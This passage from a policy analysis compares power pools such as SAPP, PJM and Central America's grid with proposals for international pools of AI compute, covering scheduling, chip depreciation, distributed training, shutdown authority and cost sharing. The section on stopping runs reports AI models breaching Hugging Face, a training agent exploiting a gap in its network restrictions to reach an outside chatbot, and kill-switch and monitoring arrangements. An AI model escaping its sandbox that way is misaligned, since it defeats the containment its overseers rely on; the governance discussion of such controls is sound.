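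Members gain less from pooling when their machines are already busy. Intel, one of the article's examples, used 85 per cent of its servers for engineering and kept those servers 90 per cent occupied, so it had little to gain from sharing. A country whose researchers always have another experiment to run would be in the same position. Pooling would let it run each job faster but would not greatly reduce the number of chips it needs.

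### China's national computing network

China is trying to run computing like a national power grid. "Using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity," Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). In 2022 the government began steering data centres towards western provinces with cheap wind and solar power, though most of the customers are in the east. Southern Africa has a similar split, with its rivers in the north and much of its electricity demand in the south. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and that data from there takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing.

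In April 2026 China's leaders made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. By June the country's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops, up 177 per cent in a year. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.)

Regions had built many of these data centres to different standards, which created what Chinese officials call "computing silos". In Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), a manager at the Zhengzhou hub of the national supercomputing network said that moving jobs between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised use of the network from under 50 per cent to full load. This is the best evidence that pooling raises use in practice, but it comes from the operator. China's daily use of AI models had also grown more than a thousandfold in two years, so the machines would probably have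 become much busier without pooling.

China has made more progress on monitoring than on dispatch. According to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), a test platform in Shenzhen was tracking 72 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity by June. In September the industry ministry announced that monitoring was nationwide, as China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported. But Zhang Huawei, who manages the scheduling product at state-owned China Mobile, told People's Daily that it was still unclear whether the network needed a single scheduling authority and how to share the benefits.

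*China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's planning commission wants market forces to play the decisive role. An official plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims for standardised links between most public computing sites by 2028. China has not yet chosen between a tight pool and a loose one, even though one government has authority over every province. Partners in an international pool would have to negotiate that choice.

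People's Daily also notes that a power grid carries electricity, whereas a computing network carries tasks and data to wherever chips are available. A country that imports electricity reveals little to its supplier, but one that sends a job abroad may be sending medical records or a half-trained model. Members of a compute pool therefore have to trust each other's security as well as each other's promises to supply compute.

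### Training can wait, but power cannot

A grid has to balance supply and demand every second, but a computing centre can queue a training job, or pause it and resume it later. Partners in a shared facility could schedule most training on a booking calendar. They would have little need for the imbalance charges that power pools rely on, because the operator can stop a job when its booked time runs out.

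Inference can tolerate less delay than training, since a hospital or a tax office needs its answer immediately. People's Daily compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane and model training to a delivery truck that can wait. The distinction between firm and non-firm electricity supply therefore applies well to compute. Members could hold firm capacity for public services and accept non-firm time for research, presumably at a lower price.

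Flexible jobs also let a data centre help the grid that powers it. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes software that slows chips down or moves work to another time or place when electricity is short. In a test, a 130-kilowatt cluster met all of the more than 200 requests from Britain's National Grid. The computing equipment in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would need about 3,600 times as much power. The host state might ask the site to cut back during a shortage, so partners would want to agree beforehand whose jobs slow down first.

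Countries can also wait only so long for compute. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. The last country in the queue above would run its job for only four months, but it would get its model a year after requesting it. By then, a free open model might well be better.

### Failures spread differently

On a connected grid, a member that takes more power than it should can destabilise the whole system and black out its neighbours. Power pools therefore have a strong reason to enforce their rules. In a federation of computing sites, a member that breaks the rules may delay others' work but does not shut down their machines. The other members would therefore have less reason to act quickly against it.

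Limits on use are easier to enforce in a compute pool than in a power pool. Electricity flows along every available path, so a power pool often cannot stop a member from overdrawing except by disconnecting it. A computer's operator can limit how many chips a user gets, or close the user's account, without affecting anyone else. However, a compute pool would have less motive than a power pool to enforce its limits.

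A single large training run is more fragile and, in this respect, more like a grid. Conventional training keeps all the chips in step, so one faulty chip can stall thousands of others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. Conventional training did useful work only 58 per cent of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips. Dividing the cluster into eight groups that could carry on without one another raised the figure to 88 per cent.

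Security is where one member's carelessness could do the most damage to the others. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* observes that nobody audits a company's electrons, but a thief who copied a jointly owned model from one member's site would steal it from all of them. Partners would therefore have as strong a reason to enforce security rules as power pools have to enforce reserve obligations.

### Chips lose value in a few years

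The Kariba dam dates from the 1950s, whereas AI chips last about four years, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. If members spread the cost of €13 billion of chips evenly over four years, they lose €3.25 billion a year, or nearly €9 million a day, whether or not anyone uses the machine. A dam that cost the same and lasted 50 years would lose €260 million a year. Spreading the cost evenly probably understates the chips' losses in the first years, because they lose most of their value early, as better ones go on sale.

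Slow diplomacy therefore harms a compute pool much more than a power pool. The West African pool took more than 18 years to open the first phase of its market, over four chip lifetimes. Even the eight-month wait in the example uses up a sixth of a chip's life. Members who cannot agree on a schedule should probably start with a poor one and revise it later, because they cannot recover the lost time.

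Long-range planning is also harder for AI compute than for electricity. SAPP's planners can look ahead to 2045, but nobody knows what chips will be on sale then. Joint plans could still cover power connections, buildings and cooling, which last longer than chips and account for about a fifth of the spending in the Centre for Future Generations' budget.

Members would also have to renew their commitment every few years. Once countries have paid for a dam, they have good reason to keep using it. A compute partnership needs new money for each generation of chips, and a dissatisfied member can decline to pay. That gives small members more influence than they would have over a finished dam, but it also exposes the facility to a possible funding crisis at each renewal.

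Older chips may stay useful for longer than four years. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on two types of Google chip, with the slowest groups 18 per cent behind the fastest. Even when they added further speed differences, the model did about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest. A partnership that added chips every year might not have to discard the old ones. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result may not hold at frontier scale.

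### Members can share one model, but few companies make the chips

Pools need scarcity rules much more for machines than for finished models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Computing capacity resembles a fishery because one person's use leaves less for others. The content of a model does not run out, although storing, maintaining and running it still costs money.

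If one model suited all three countries in the earlier example, they could avoid their queue by training it once, on 30,000 chips for four months, and each taking a copy. They would have to agree on its languages, safety rules and testing. Power pools have no comparable dispute, because electricity users do not care which power station supplied them. A shared model would therefore replace a dispute about scheduling with one about the model's content, on which power pools offer little guidance.

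Power pools are also a less useful guide to dealing with suppliers. Members of SAPP own rivers and coal, whereas members of a compute pool would have to buy chips from a handful of companies, subject to export controls that could give an outside government power over them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it is much easier to deny someone chips than data, algorithms or trained models. China has turned to its own suppliers, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, in Tennessee.

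### Training one model across several sites

Electricity from ten power stations can run one factory, but combining chips at ten sites for one training run is harder, because distant chips can delay the others at every step. Engineers can reduce the delay by building very fast links between the sites or by making the sites communicate less often.

Fast links between data centres are affordable for very large projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Google has divided training between nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across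 two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a network of sites that work on a single job.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus until they run out of power there, because a network is harder to manage and needs more permits. Microsoft's sites also all belong to one company, whereas a federation would need several governments to approve the route. Oceans would be another obstacle because each link in Epoch AI's plan would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Neighbouring European countries might manage a smaller version, but Canada and Japan would probably need the other approach.

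That approach resembles federated learning, in that the sites train separately for many steps before combining their changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using the approach to train what was then the largest model of its kind over ordinary internet connections. The paper compares the model with two earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a run by Google over faster links between its own data centres.

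| Model | Sites and links | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 groups of chips | 10 billion | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience, early version | Internet | 40 billion | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone with suitable chips | 72 billion | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Google's test model | Four US regions, links of 2–5 gigabits a second | 12 billion | Trained over 20 times faster than with conventional methods |

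Covenant-72B did about as well on MMLU as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6 per cent. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in a conventional data centre and released it in 2023, so Covenant-72B is far behind the current frontier. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 200 times larger.

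Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs. It reported that internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but did not project that they would catch up this decade. The main obstacle is assembling enough chips. National supercomputers could supply far more chips than volunteers do, so a federation of states has better prospects than these figures suggest.

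A machine the size of JUPITER would need about four months for a training run of 10^26 operations. Three such machines could finish it in about 40 days if splitting the run between them caused no losses. Epoch AI interpreted earlier experiments as showing that splitting a run among eight sites was like losing a third of the computing power. At that rate the three machines would need about 60 days. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss of quality when they split training among eight groups of chips, but their largest model had 9 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test at the scale the federation would need.

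Some newer kinds of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the better attempts, which different sites can generate separately. Prime Intellect, an American company, collected attempts from more than 800 groups of chips to train its INTELLECT-2 model. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says training has changed from one large job into a range of workloads with different requirements. Partners could keep the work that needs tightly connected chips at the largest site and do the rest in their own countries.

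Members could also use one another's spare chips, as members of power pools use one another's surplus electricity. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a day–night cycle in which a small training run could at times use four times its normal number of chips. The run finished 38 per cent sooner, while conventional training with the same extra chips finished 20 per cent sooner.

Google's method gives every site a complete copy of the model. If a member pulled out during a run, the others could carry on, but the departing member would still have the model as it stood that day. Epoch AI describes another method, which divides the parameters so that no site needs to hold them all. That would make it harder for a member to leave with the whole model, but the partners would be more exposed if a site holding an essential part shut down.

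## Who gets the power, and who gets the machine

Members of a shared computer would soon argue about whose job runs now, on how many chips, and whose job waits. Power pools face a similar question in dispatch, which is deciding which plants run and how much power each produces. PJM gives that decision to one control room, Central America has a regional operator above six national ones, and southern Africa leaves it to each member.

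### One control room

In PJM, companies tell the control room how much power their plants can produce and at what price. The control room runs the cheapest plants first, whoever owns them, until supply meets demand. When a transmission line reaches its limit, the control room starts a more expensive plant on the other side of the bottleneck. A company's plant may therefore sit idle while a rival's runs all day.

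One company often owns the cheapest plant while another has the customers who need the power, so the members need a rule for dividing the savings. For decades PJM set the price halfway between the two companies' costs, and the old New England pool divided its savings by its own formula. Suppose one company can generate 100 extra megawatt-hours at $20 each, but its neighbour would spend $50 each using its own plant. The control room runs the cheaper plant, which saves $3,000. Under PJM's rule, the neighbour pays $35 per megawatt-hour, and each company comes out $1,500 ahead.

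PJM has since moved to prices that vary by location, so power costs more where the lines are full. Oseni and Pollitt, in *The promotion of regional integration of electricity markets*, doubt that European governments would accept this, because politicians would have to defend price rises caused by bottlenecks across a border.

Central control can save a lot of money. In Kunz and Zerrahn's model of Germany in 2011, cited by Oseni and Pollitt, managing congestion cost about €180 million with the country's four separate grid operators and €30 million with one. But individual members can end up much worse off. Gately modelled cooperation among three regions of southern India in 1974 and found that total operating costs fell by a fifth, while those of one region, Kerala–Mysore, tripled because it sent its cheap hydropower to the others. Kerala–Mysore would have needed compensation to join willingly,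 and Oseni and Pollitt warn that such payments can prevent an agreement when governments find them hard to enforce.

The owner of the best machine in a compute pool could be in the same position. If a central scheduler sent everyone's urgent jobs to the fastest site, the members as a group would finish sooner, but that site's own researchers would wait longer.

### A regional operator above the national ones

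Central America's governments kept their own control rooms. Cross-border trade works in four steps:

1. Each national operator plans which plants will meet its own country's demand.
2. Companies that want to trade declare their contracts and offers for the next day, including where the power will enter and leave the regional grid.
3. The regional operator, EOR, selects the exchanges that are worthwhile and that the lines can carry.
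4. The national operators adjust their plants to deliver those exchanges.

This requires less of governments than PJM's system does, since the regional operator can use only the power that companies offer. Oseni and Pollitt put cross-border trade at 2 per cent of consumption in 2012, before the regional line was complete. Most of the trade was under bilateral contracts.

### Trade at each member's discretion

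Most SAPP trade takes place under bilateral contracts, in which two utilities agree on an amount, a price and a period, which may be several years. The pool later added a day-ahead market, in which members send the Harare centre their bids and offers for each hour of the following day and the centre matches them. This market could use only the transmission capacity that bilateral contracts had left. In September 2013, buyers and sellers completed only about 25 per cent of the trades they bid for, which Oseni and Pollitt blame on the shortage of lines.

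The pool's competitive markets are still small. They handled 332.7 gigawatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, about a tenth of what Eskom, South Africa's state utility, exported in an average quarter of 2021. Eskom's exports that year totaled 13,497 gigawatt-hours, according to the Democratic Alliance (2022), then the country's main opposition party.

Oseni and Pollitt think a small country can have good reasons to prefer a fixed price for years over a volatile one set daily. They still favour short-term markets, partly because daily prices help buyers and sellers decide what a long contract should cost. Their figures for 2012 cover selected members of each pool:

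| Pool | Who decides which plants run | Cross-border trade, as a share of consumption | Share of cross-border line capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | National companies, trading through a joint exchange | 28% | 39% |
| SAPP | Each member | 21% | 50% |
| WAPP | Each member | 5% | 9% |
| Central America | Regional operator above six national ones | 2% | 4% |

The Southern African Power Pool (SAPP) traded ten times as large a share of its power as Central America did, although SAPP had few binding rules and Central America had a treaty, a regulator and a regional operator. Oseni and Pollitt suggest that South Africa's surplus power plants explain SAPP's success. A compute pool would likewise have little to trade if its members had all filled their own machines, however good its scheduling rules were.

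Countries that keep control at home give up savings from trade. The southern African study of the early 1990s estimated these savings at 20 per cent of the cost of the region's power system. Hobbs and colleagues estimated in 2005 that linking the Dutch and Belgian markets would be worth about €200 million a year to Belgium, provided the largest producer did not start exploiting its market power. Both estimates assume well-run trade, and a real pool with weak lines would capture only part of the gain.

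National operators can also favour their own customers when the lines are full. The European Commission brought a competition case against Sweden's operator for moving congestion from inside the country to its borders, which reduced trade with its neighbours. A host state that ran a shared computer would face a similar temptation to favour its own researchers whenever they were waiting.

### Eskom's exports during the blackouts

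Reserves can cover the sudden loss of a power station, but a shortage that lasts for months forces a pool to decide who goes without. Eskom has faced this repeatedly, rationing electricity at home through rotating planned blackouts, known as load shedding, while also supplying most of South Africa's neighbours.

Exports took about 6 per cent of the available electricity in 2009, or 0.7 per cent after subtracting imports, according to *Reply by Minister of Public Enterprises, B Hogan*. Hogan told parliament that exports did not take priority over domestic supply and that Eskom followed the terms of each contract. Those terms were not always clear, since Hogan called the contracts with Lesotho and Namibia firm in one part of the reply and non-firm in another.

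The difference mattered a great deal in a shortage. According to JustMoney, a South African personal finance site, Eskom stopped non-firm exports during emergencies and cut firm ones by 10 per cent. Neighbours had to run their own plants at full capacity and pass the 10 per cent cut on to their customers. Large industrial customers abroad lost power on the terms of their individual contracts. Engineering News' *Eskom imposes same 10% reduction stipulation on neighbouring countries* gives the amounts Eskom was supplying in 2015:

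| Country | Supply (MW) | During load shedding | Possible loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 950 | Depended on the contract | Unknown |
| Namibia | 440 | Eskom could stop supply | 440 |
| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | 250 | 10% cut | 25 |
| Botswana | 100 | Eskom could stop supply | 100 |
| Lesotho | 90 | 10% cut | 9 |

Eskom could recover 574 megawatts from the four smaller customers, of which 540 would come from Namibia and Botswana. Mozambique had more protection because South Africa bought 1,448 megawatts from it, so Eskom could have lost more power in a dispute than it saved. Lesotho and Swaziland had nothing comparable to withhold and depended on their contracts.

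Botswana's case shows how much a contract's dates matter. Botswana had a firm contract from 2007 to 2012, but by 2015 Eskom could stop its supply entirely.

Load shedding did not always end non-firm exports, however. In December 2019, during another round of blackouts, Eskom's chief operating officer, Jan Oberholzer, told reporters that the company was exporting to Zimbabwe under a contract that supplied power only if it was available (Engineering News, *Eskom*). Eskom may have had power to spare at some hours but not others.

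By about 2021, Eskom had promised its foreign customers roughly 1,700 megawatts, plus non-firm supply and up to 300 megawatts of standby power for Mozambique. The figures come from a ministerial reply on People's Assembly, a website that tracks South Africa's parliament. More than half of the 1,700 megawatts was promised to the company that supplies Mozambique's Mozal aluminium smelter.

Then the shortage became much worse. Eskom (2023) estimated that it cut 13,476 gigawatt-hours of demand and shed load on 280 days in the year to March 2023, up from 1,605 gigawatt-hours and 65 days the year before. During severe blackouts in July 2022, the Democratic Alliance complained that supplying other countries at the expense of South Africans was unfair.

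Annual totals make the complaint look stronger than it is. The electricity Eskom failed to supply that year almost equals what it exported in 2021, but blackouts are worst when demand peaks, while the Mozal smelter takes power day and night. If Mozal took its full 950 megawatts all year, it accounted for about 60 per cent of the 2021 exports. Cutting it off completely would also have risked the larger supply coming back from Mozambique.

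Eskom shed load on all 183 days from April to September 2023. Its *Commentary on Interim Results* (2023) reports that sales fell by 5.1 terawatt-hours at home and 0.6 abroad from the same months of 2022. If exports in 2022 were close to their 2021 rate, the drop abroad was about 9 per cent, against less than 6 per cent at home. Some of the fall came from weak demand and customers' own solar panels rather than the blackouts.

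Some neighbours lost far more. According to Windhoek Observer's *Power imports from Eskom reached N$1.5 billion*, Namibia's imports from Eskom fell 74 per cent, from 1,653 gigawatt-hours in 2022 to 423 in 2024, though Namibia may also have found other suppliers.

Eskom's plants have since improved, and its international sales rose by 40 per cent in the year to March 2025, partly because drought had left its neighbours short of hydropower. Namibia and Botswana received firm agreements from 1 April 2025 (Kaira, *Eskom's improved performance benefits Namibia's grid*). But Eskom told Business Report (2026) that non-firm exports are possible only when it has enough supply and does not need load shedding.

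Sellers are most willing to offer firm contracts when they have power to spare, but buyers need those contracts most during shortages. A small member of a compute pool should therefore negotiate its guaranteed share while the machine still has spare capacity, and the guarantee should last longer than a shortage is likely to. Politics can still override a contract, as when Nigeria cut Niger's power supply in 2023.

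### Firm contracts in Central America

In southern Africa, the company that sells the power also decides when it has too little to deliver. Central America's regulator, CRIE, has given the regional operator more say in that decision under rules that took effect on 1 May 2025.

CRIE (2025) requires the operator to check that the seller in a firm contract has offered enough power on the regional market to cover what its buyer needs. If a Guatemalan plant has sold 50 megawatt-hours to El Salvador but can produce only 30, it must have promised in advance to buy the other 20 from someone else. Without that promise, the operator reduces the contract to 30.

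A computer program then selects the next day's exchanges. It assigns each megawatt-hour of undelivered firm power a cost at least as high as the highest price any buyer has offered, so a richer buyer should not be able to outbid a firm contract. Non-firm contracts get whatever capacity is left, which may be none. If the operator still has to cut a firm contract, it follows a published procedure and reports to CRIE within five working days.

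The guarantee applies only as far as technically feasible, and the rules are too new to have much of a record. But they give small buyers an operator that owns no power plants and makes cuts in a known order, which Eskom's customers lacked.

The Nordic market relies more on price. When Norway's reservoirs ran low in the winter of 2002–03, prices rose sharply and the market kept its political support. Oseni and Pollitt cite research that attributes that support partly to financial contracts, which let buyers protect themselves against price rises, and to a shared understanding that high prices encourage investment. Rationing by price works best among countries of similar wealth, and in a southern African auction Lesotho's households would have to bid against aluminium smelters.

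### A fifth of the machine, wanted for three months

A shared computer could divide its time by fixed shares, a queue with priorities, peer review or a market. The differences are clearest when a request is hard to accommodate. For example, a member with 20 per cent of the time on a 30,000-chip machine might want all the chips for three months, enough for a training run of almost 10^26 operations.

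Twenty per cent of a year is 73 days of the whole machine. The member wants 91 days, so it would be 18 days short whichever dates it got.

With a fixed share, the member would get 6,000 chips and need 15 months if it had to spread its time evenly. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, which would rule this out. If the member could use its time in blocks, it could start in October, use 73 days before New Year and take the remaining 18 from the next year's allowance. Nobody would have to lend it anything, but the other members would be unable to use the machine for three months. EuroHPC's proportional access gives a member a similar claim to hours, but whether those hours are useful for a large run depends on the schedule.

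**A queue.** Many supercomputer centres lower a user's priority in the queue once it has used more than its share. Under such a system, the member could run on any chips the others left idle and give them back on request. If the others used 60 per cent of the machine on average, the job would take about seven and a half months. If they used their full 80 per cent, it would take 15 months, as under an even share. This is non-firm supply, so the member would not know at the start when the job would finish.

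Independent scientists could decide by peer review whether a job deserves time on the machine, as they do for the EU's part of EuroHPC machines. This suits a safety laboratory that publishes its results, since reviewers can compare the likely value of different experiments. Peer review is much harder to apply to a frontier model, because reviewers from competing countries would see one another's plans, and a government that had paid for a fifth of the machine might receive no time on it.

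In a market, the member would need to get 73 days of machine time from its partners to have the whole machine for the three months it wants. It could offer its own 55 days from the rest of the year in exchange for 55 of those and buy the other 18. Those 18 days come to 13 million chip-hours, which would cost $39 million at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A partner with a 5 per cent share could hold out for a higher price, but the member could run on the other 95 per cent and finish only five days late.

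SAPP's experience suggests that partners would begin with private swaps of this kind, because the buyer needs three months in a row and can't be sure of getting them in an hourly market. They would also have to settle who pays for the time. Oseni and Pollitt cite a model in which connecting a region that sells power at average cost to one with a competitive market leaves the two worse off overall. If one government gave its researchers free machine time and another charged full price, trade could likewise shift time towards the subsidised researchers even when their work was less valuable.

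A combination is probably best. The partners could reserve some chips as firm capacity for hospitals and other public services, let members use their shares in blocks for large runs, and allow them to trade the rest. If they reserved 10 per cent, the three-month job would take 101 days on the remaining 27,000 chips. They would also need to agree on which work to cut first in a shortage. If a fault took out a fifth of the chips and training jobs were cut first, as non-firm contracts are in Central America, the public services could carry on as normal.

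Federation comes closest to having such rules already, with EuroHPC's agreed schedules and emergency access, but it has no market where states can trade their computing time.

The plans for a joint facility mostly avoid the question by having managers divide the machine among research programmes. This works while members want the same research, but it helps them little in a dispute like this one.

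In a partnership led by Washington, the American government decides. An ally in Belfield's version would know when a large run was coming but could not change the order of runs. An ally in the Carnegie coalition would depend on its contracts with American companies, much as Namibia depended on Eskom. Countries that refuse to share a machine don't have to negotiate a queue, but as customers they face the same risk. Leicht's framework agreements could give them firm terms with the companies, although the American government could still interrupt the supply, as it did in June.

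### Who can stop a run

A member might also want to stop someone else's job because it looks dangerous. Grid operators have long had the authority to disconnect customers in an emergency, but AI companies are still working out an equivalent.

OpenAI changed its procedures in August 2026, after several of its models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Under the new rules, automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run.

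A month later, on 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off 12 minutes after the first successful query and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed.

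In November OpenAI described Control Room, a new central system that tracks and stops models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to halt the models if it goes down itself. Other layers of protection, covered in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, include sandboxes that isolate models during research and close monitoring of models that staff use.

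The 35 seconds start only when somebody has decided to stop. At OpenAI one company employs the people who make that decision, but a shared facility would have to choose between several candidates:

- **The governing board.** A vote would be legitimate but slow. If a stop needed 75 per cent of the votes, as EuroHPC's decisions about particular machines do, a state with just over a quarter could keep its own dangerous job running.
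- **Any member.** This would be quick but easy to abuse. Stopping the 30,000-chip machine for a day would waste about $2.2 million of computing time at $3 per chip-hour, and a member with a rival project might consider the delay worth the argument.
- **The site's operator.** Trained staff could act within minutes, as they do in an electricity control room. The other members would have to trust that the operator was not favouring the host state.

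Under Central America's rule on firm contracts, the operator acts first and explains itself to the regulator within five working days. This is a sensible pattern for a compute facility. Any member could raise an alarm, and the operator would have to pause the job if the operator could not rule out a danger within 30 minutes. The board would then review the decision. If the alarm proved false, the member whose job was paused could recover the lost time from a common allowance, which would make the mistake easier to forgive.

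The partners would need a separate rule for restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In a joint facility, a member could also delay a rival by refusing to accept its evidence. An independent panel with a deadline would limit that risk, though the panel would have to understand the newest models.

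Stopping a model is harder when it runs in several places. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run across data centres designed to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. A federation that trained one model at eight sites would need all eight hosts to obey a halt order. If each site had a complete copy of the model, any one host could keep it running by refusing.

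Governments may also claim the power to shut down a facility. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy proposed a different bill that would leave that decision to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Under the first bill, the secretary might be able to shut down a joint facility in the United States regardless of what its members had agreed.

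Proposals for a partnership led by one state are the most specific about who could shut the machine down. Belfield would leave the decision with Washington, while Forethought would give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres. EuroHPC's rules are more useful for sharing computing time than for stopping a dangerous run. MAGIC would have the facility's researchers stop building when they could not show that the next model was safe, but that rule is meant for planning, not emergencies. Campaigners for red lines want an international agency to check compliance, but an agency modelled on the IAEA would have to ask a government to shut the machine down. Leaders could use Forethought's switches without anyone's permission, so the founders would need a penalty for a leader who used one to delay a competitor.

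## Who pays for shared infrastructure

Partners in a shared facility have to agree on how to divide its cost. The simplest rule is equal shares, so six countries would each pay a sixth. Under the territorial rule, each country pays for the part of a power line in its own territory, however much its neighbours use it. Other rules charge members by size or use, for example in proportion to the electricity they consume or the power they send down the line. Under the beneficiary-pays rule, each member pays in proportion to what it gains.

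Suppose a transmission line costs $100 million and is worth $90 million to one country, $45 million to a second and $15 million to a third. Under a "beneficiary pays" rule, they contribute in proportion to their gains, paying $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and each keeps a third of its gain. Equal shares would cost each country about $33 million, so the third would lose about $18 million by joining. Under beneficiary pays, no country loses by joining as long as the total gain exceeds the cost.

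*Guidelines on Transmission Pricing and Cost Allocation for Regional Power Trade* (2026), from the World Bank's energy programme, ESMAP, ranks benefit first as the basis for dividing a transmission line's cost among its users. But a line's benefits arrive over decades and are hard to predict, so the guidelines accept measured use as a substitute.

The Southern African Power Pool (SAPP) first charged each user a flat 7.5 per cent of the energy it moved. Some utilities never accepted this, and in 2003 SAPP began basing charges on an estimate of how much each trade loads the lines. ESMAP thinks charging by trade is wrong in principle, because a sale between two companies barely changes where power physically flows. Charges for cross-border trade often end up several times higher than they should be. SAPP is now working on a third method.

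### Equal shares in Central America

The six Central American governments chose equal contributions for SIEPAC, the 1,800-kilometre line that joins their grids, although Guatemala's economy is about five times the size of Nicaragua's. Cheap loans made this easier. ESMAP's *Central American Electric Interconnection System (SIEPAC) Case Study* (2010) sets out the financing when the expected cost was $405 million:

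| Source | $ million | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), soft loans | 50 | 40 years at 1% |
| IDB, ordinary loans | 120 | 25 years at 6% |
| Spanish fund, through the IDB | 70 | 35 years at 2% |
| Central American Bank for Economic Integration | 100 | 20 years at 6.5% |
| CAF, a Latin American development bank | 15 | Not given |
| Shareholders' equity | 50 | Return of 11–12% |

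The IDB lent to each country's state utility, and the utilities put equal amounts into EPR, the company that owns the line. EPR repays the loans and the governments guarantee them. Honduras and Nicaragua, the two poorest members, got soft loans. Ignoring the grace period, repaying $10 million takes about $300,000 a year on soft terms and nearly $800,000 on ordinary terms.

The IDB also would not release its money until the regional regulator and operator existed and the governments had agreed on interim market rules. A compute partnership of rich countries would probably have no outside lender requiring it to write the access rules before buying the chips.

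The line eventually cost $494 million, according to IDB's *Integración eléctrica centroamericana*, partly because EPR chose towers that could carry a second circuit. Companies from nine countries now each own 11.11 per cent of EPR. The six member states' combined stake fell from three quarters to two thirds when Mexico's state utility joined.

EPR recovers its costs from users in three steps. It first receives the income earned when electricity is worth more at one end of a line than at the other, then a toll based on the power that flows. A further charge on all participants covers whatever remains. The regulator defined a method for tracing each country's use in 2009 but did not apply it until about 2018. Until then, consumers in each country paid for the regional lines inside it, and the countries shared the cost of cross-border links in proportion to demand.

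The benefits were far from equal. The IDB estimated what each country gained from regional trade between June 2013 and December 2015, before it paid the charges:

| Country | Gain ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 109.5 | 36% |
| Honduras | 68.1 | 22% |
| Costa Rica | 65.4 | 21% |
| El Salvador | 33.3 | 11% |
| Panama | 22.0 | 7% |
| Nicaragua | 6.7 | 2% |

Charges for the lines and the regional institutions took $173 million of the countries' combined gain of $305 million, and El Salvador and Panama had net losses. If the charges had been proportional to the gains, every country would have kept 43 per cent of its gain, and Panama would have been $9.5 million ahead. The IDB wants governments to agree a new treaty protocol that settles how to treat transmission charges and duties on regional trade. Despite its large gain, Guatemala later gave notice that it would leave.

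These figures count only the gains from trade, which were never the main reason to build the line. The IDB's studies found that trade alone would not repay the investment if demand grew slowly. A 2011 study put the net benefit at about $950 million if the countries also planned their power stations together, with 80 per cent of it from cheaper construction. The six governments had divided the cost of the line without committing to the joint planning that would make the investment worthwhile. Countries sharing a computer could make the same mistake if each still bought a national machine as large as the one it would have bought without the shared computer.

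The next stage is financed in a similar way. BNamericas' *Financing nod for Central America power grid expansion* reports that the regulator approved $46.5 million to add a second circuit on two stretches, with the Central American bank lending 80 per cent.

### Fixed shares on the Senegal River

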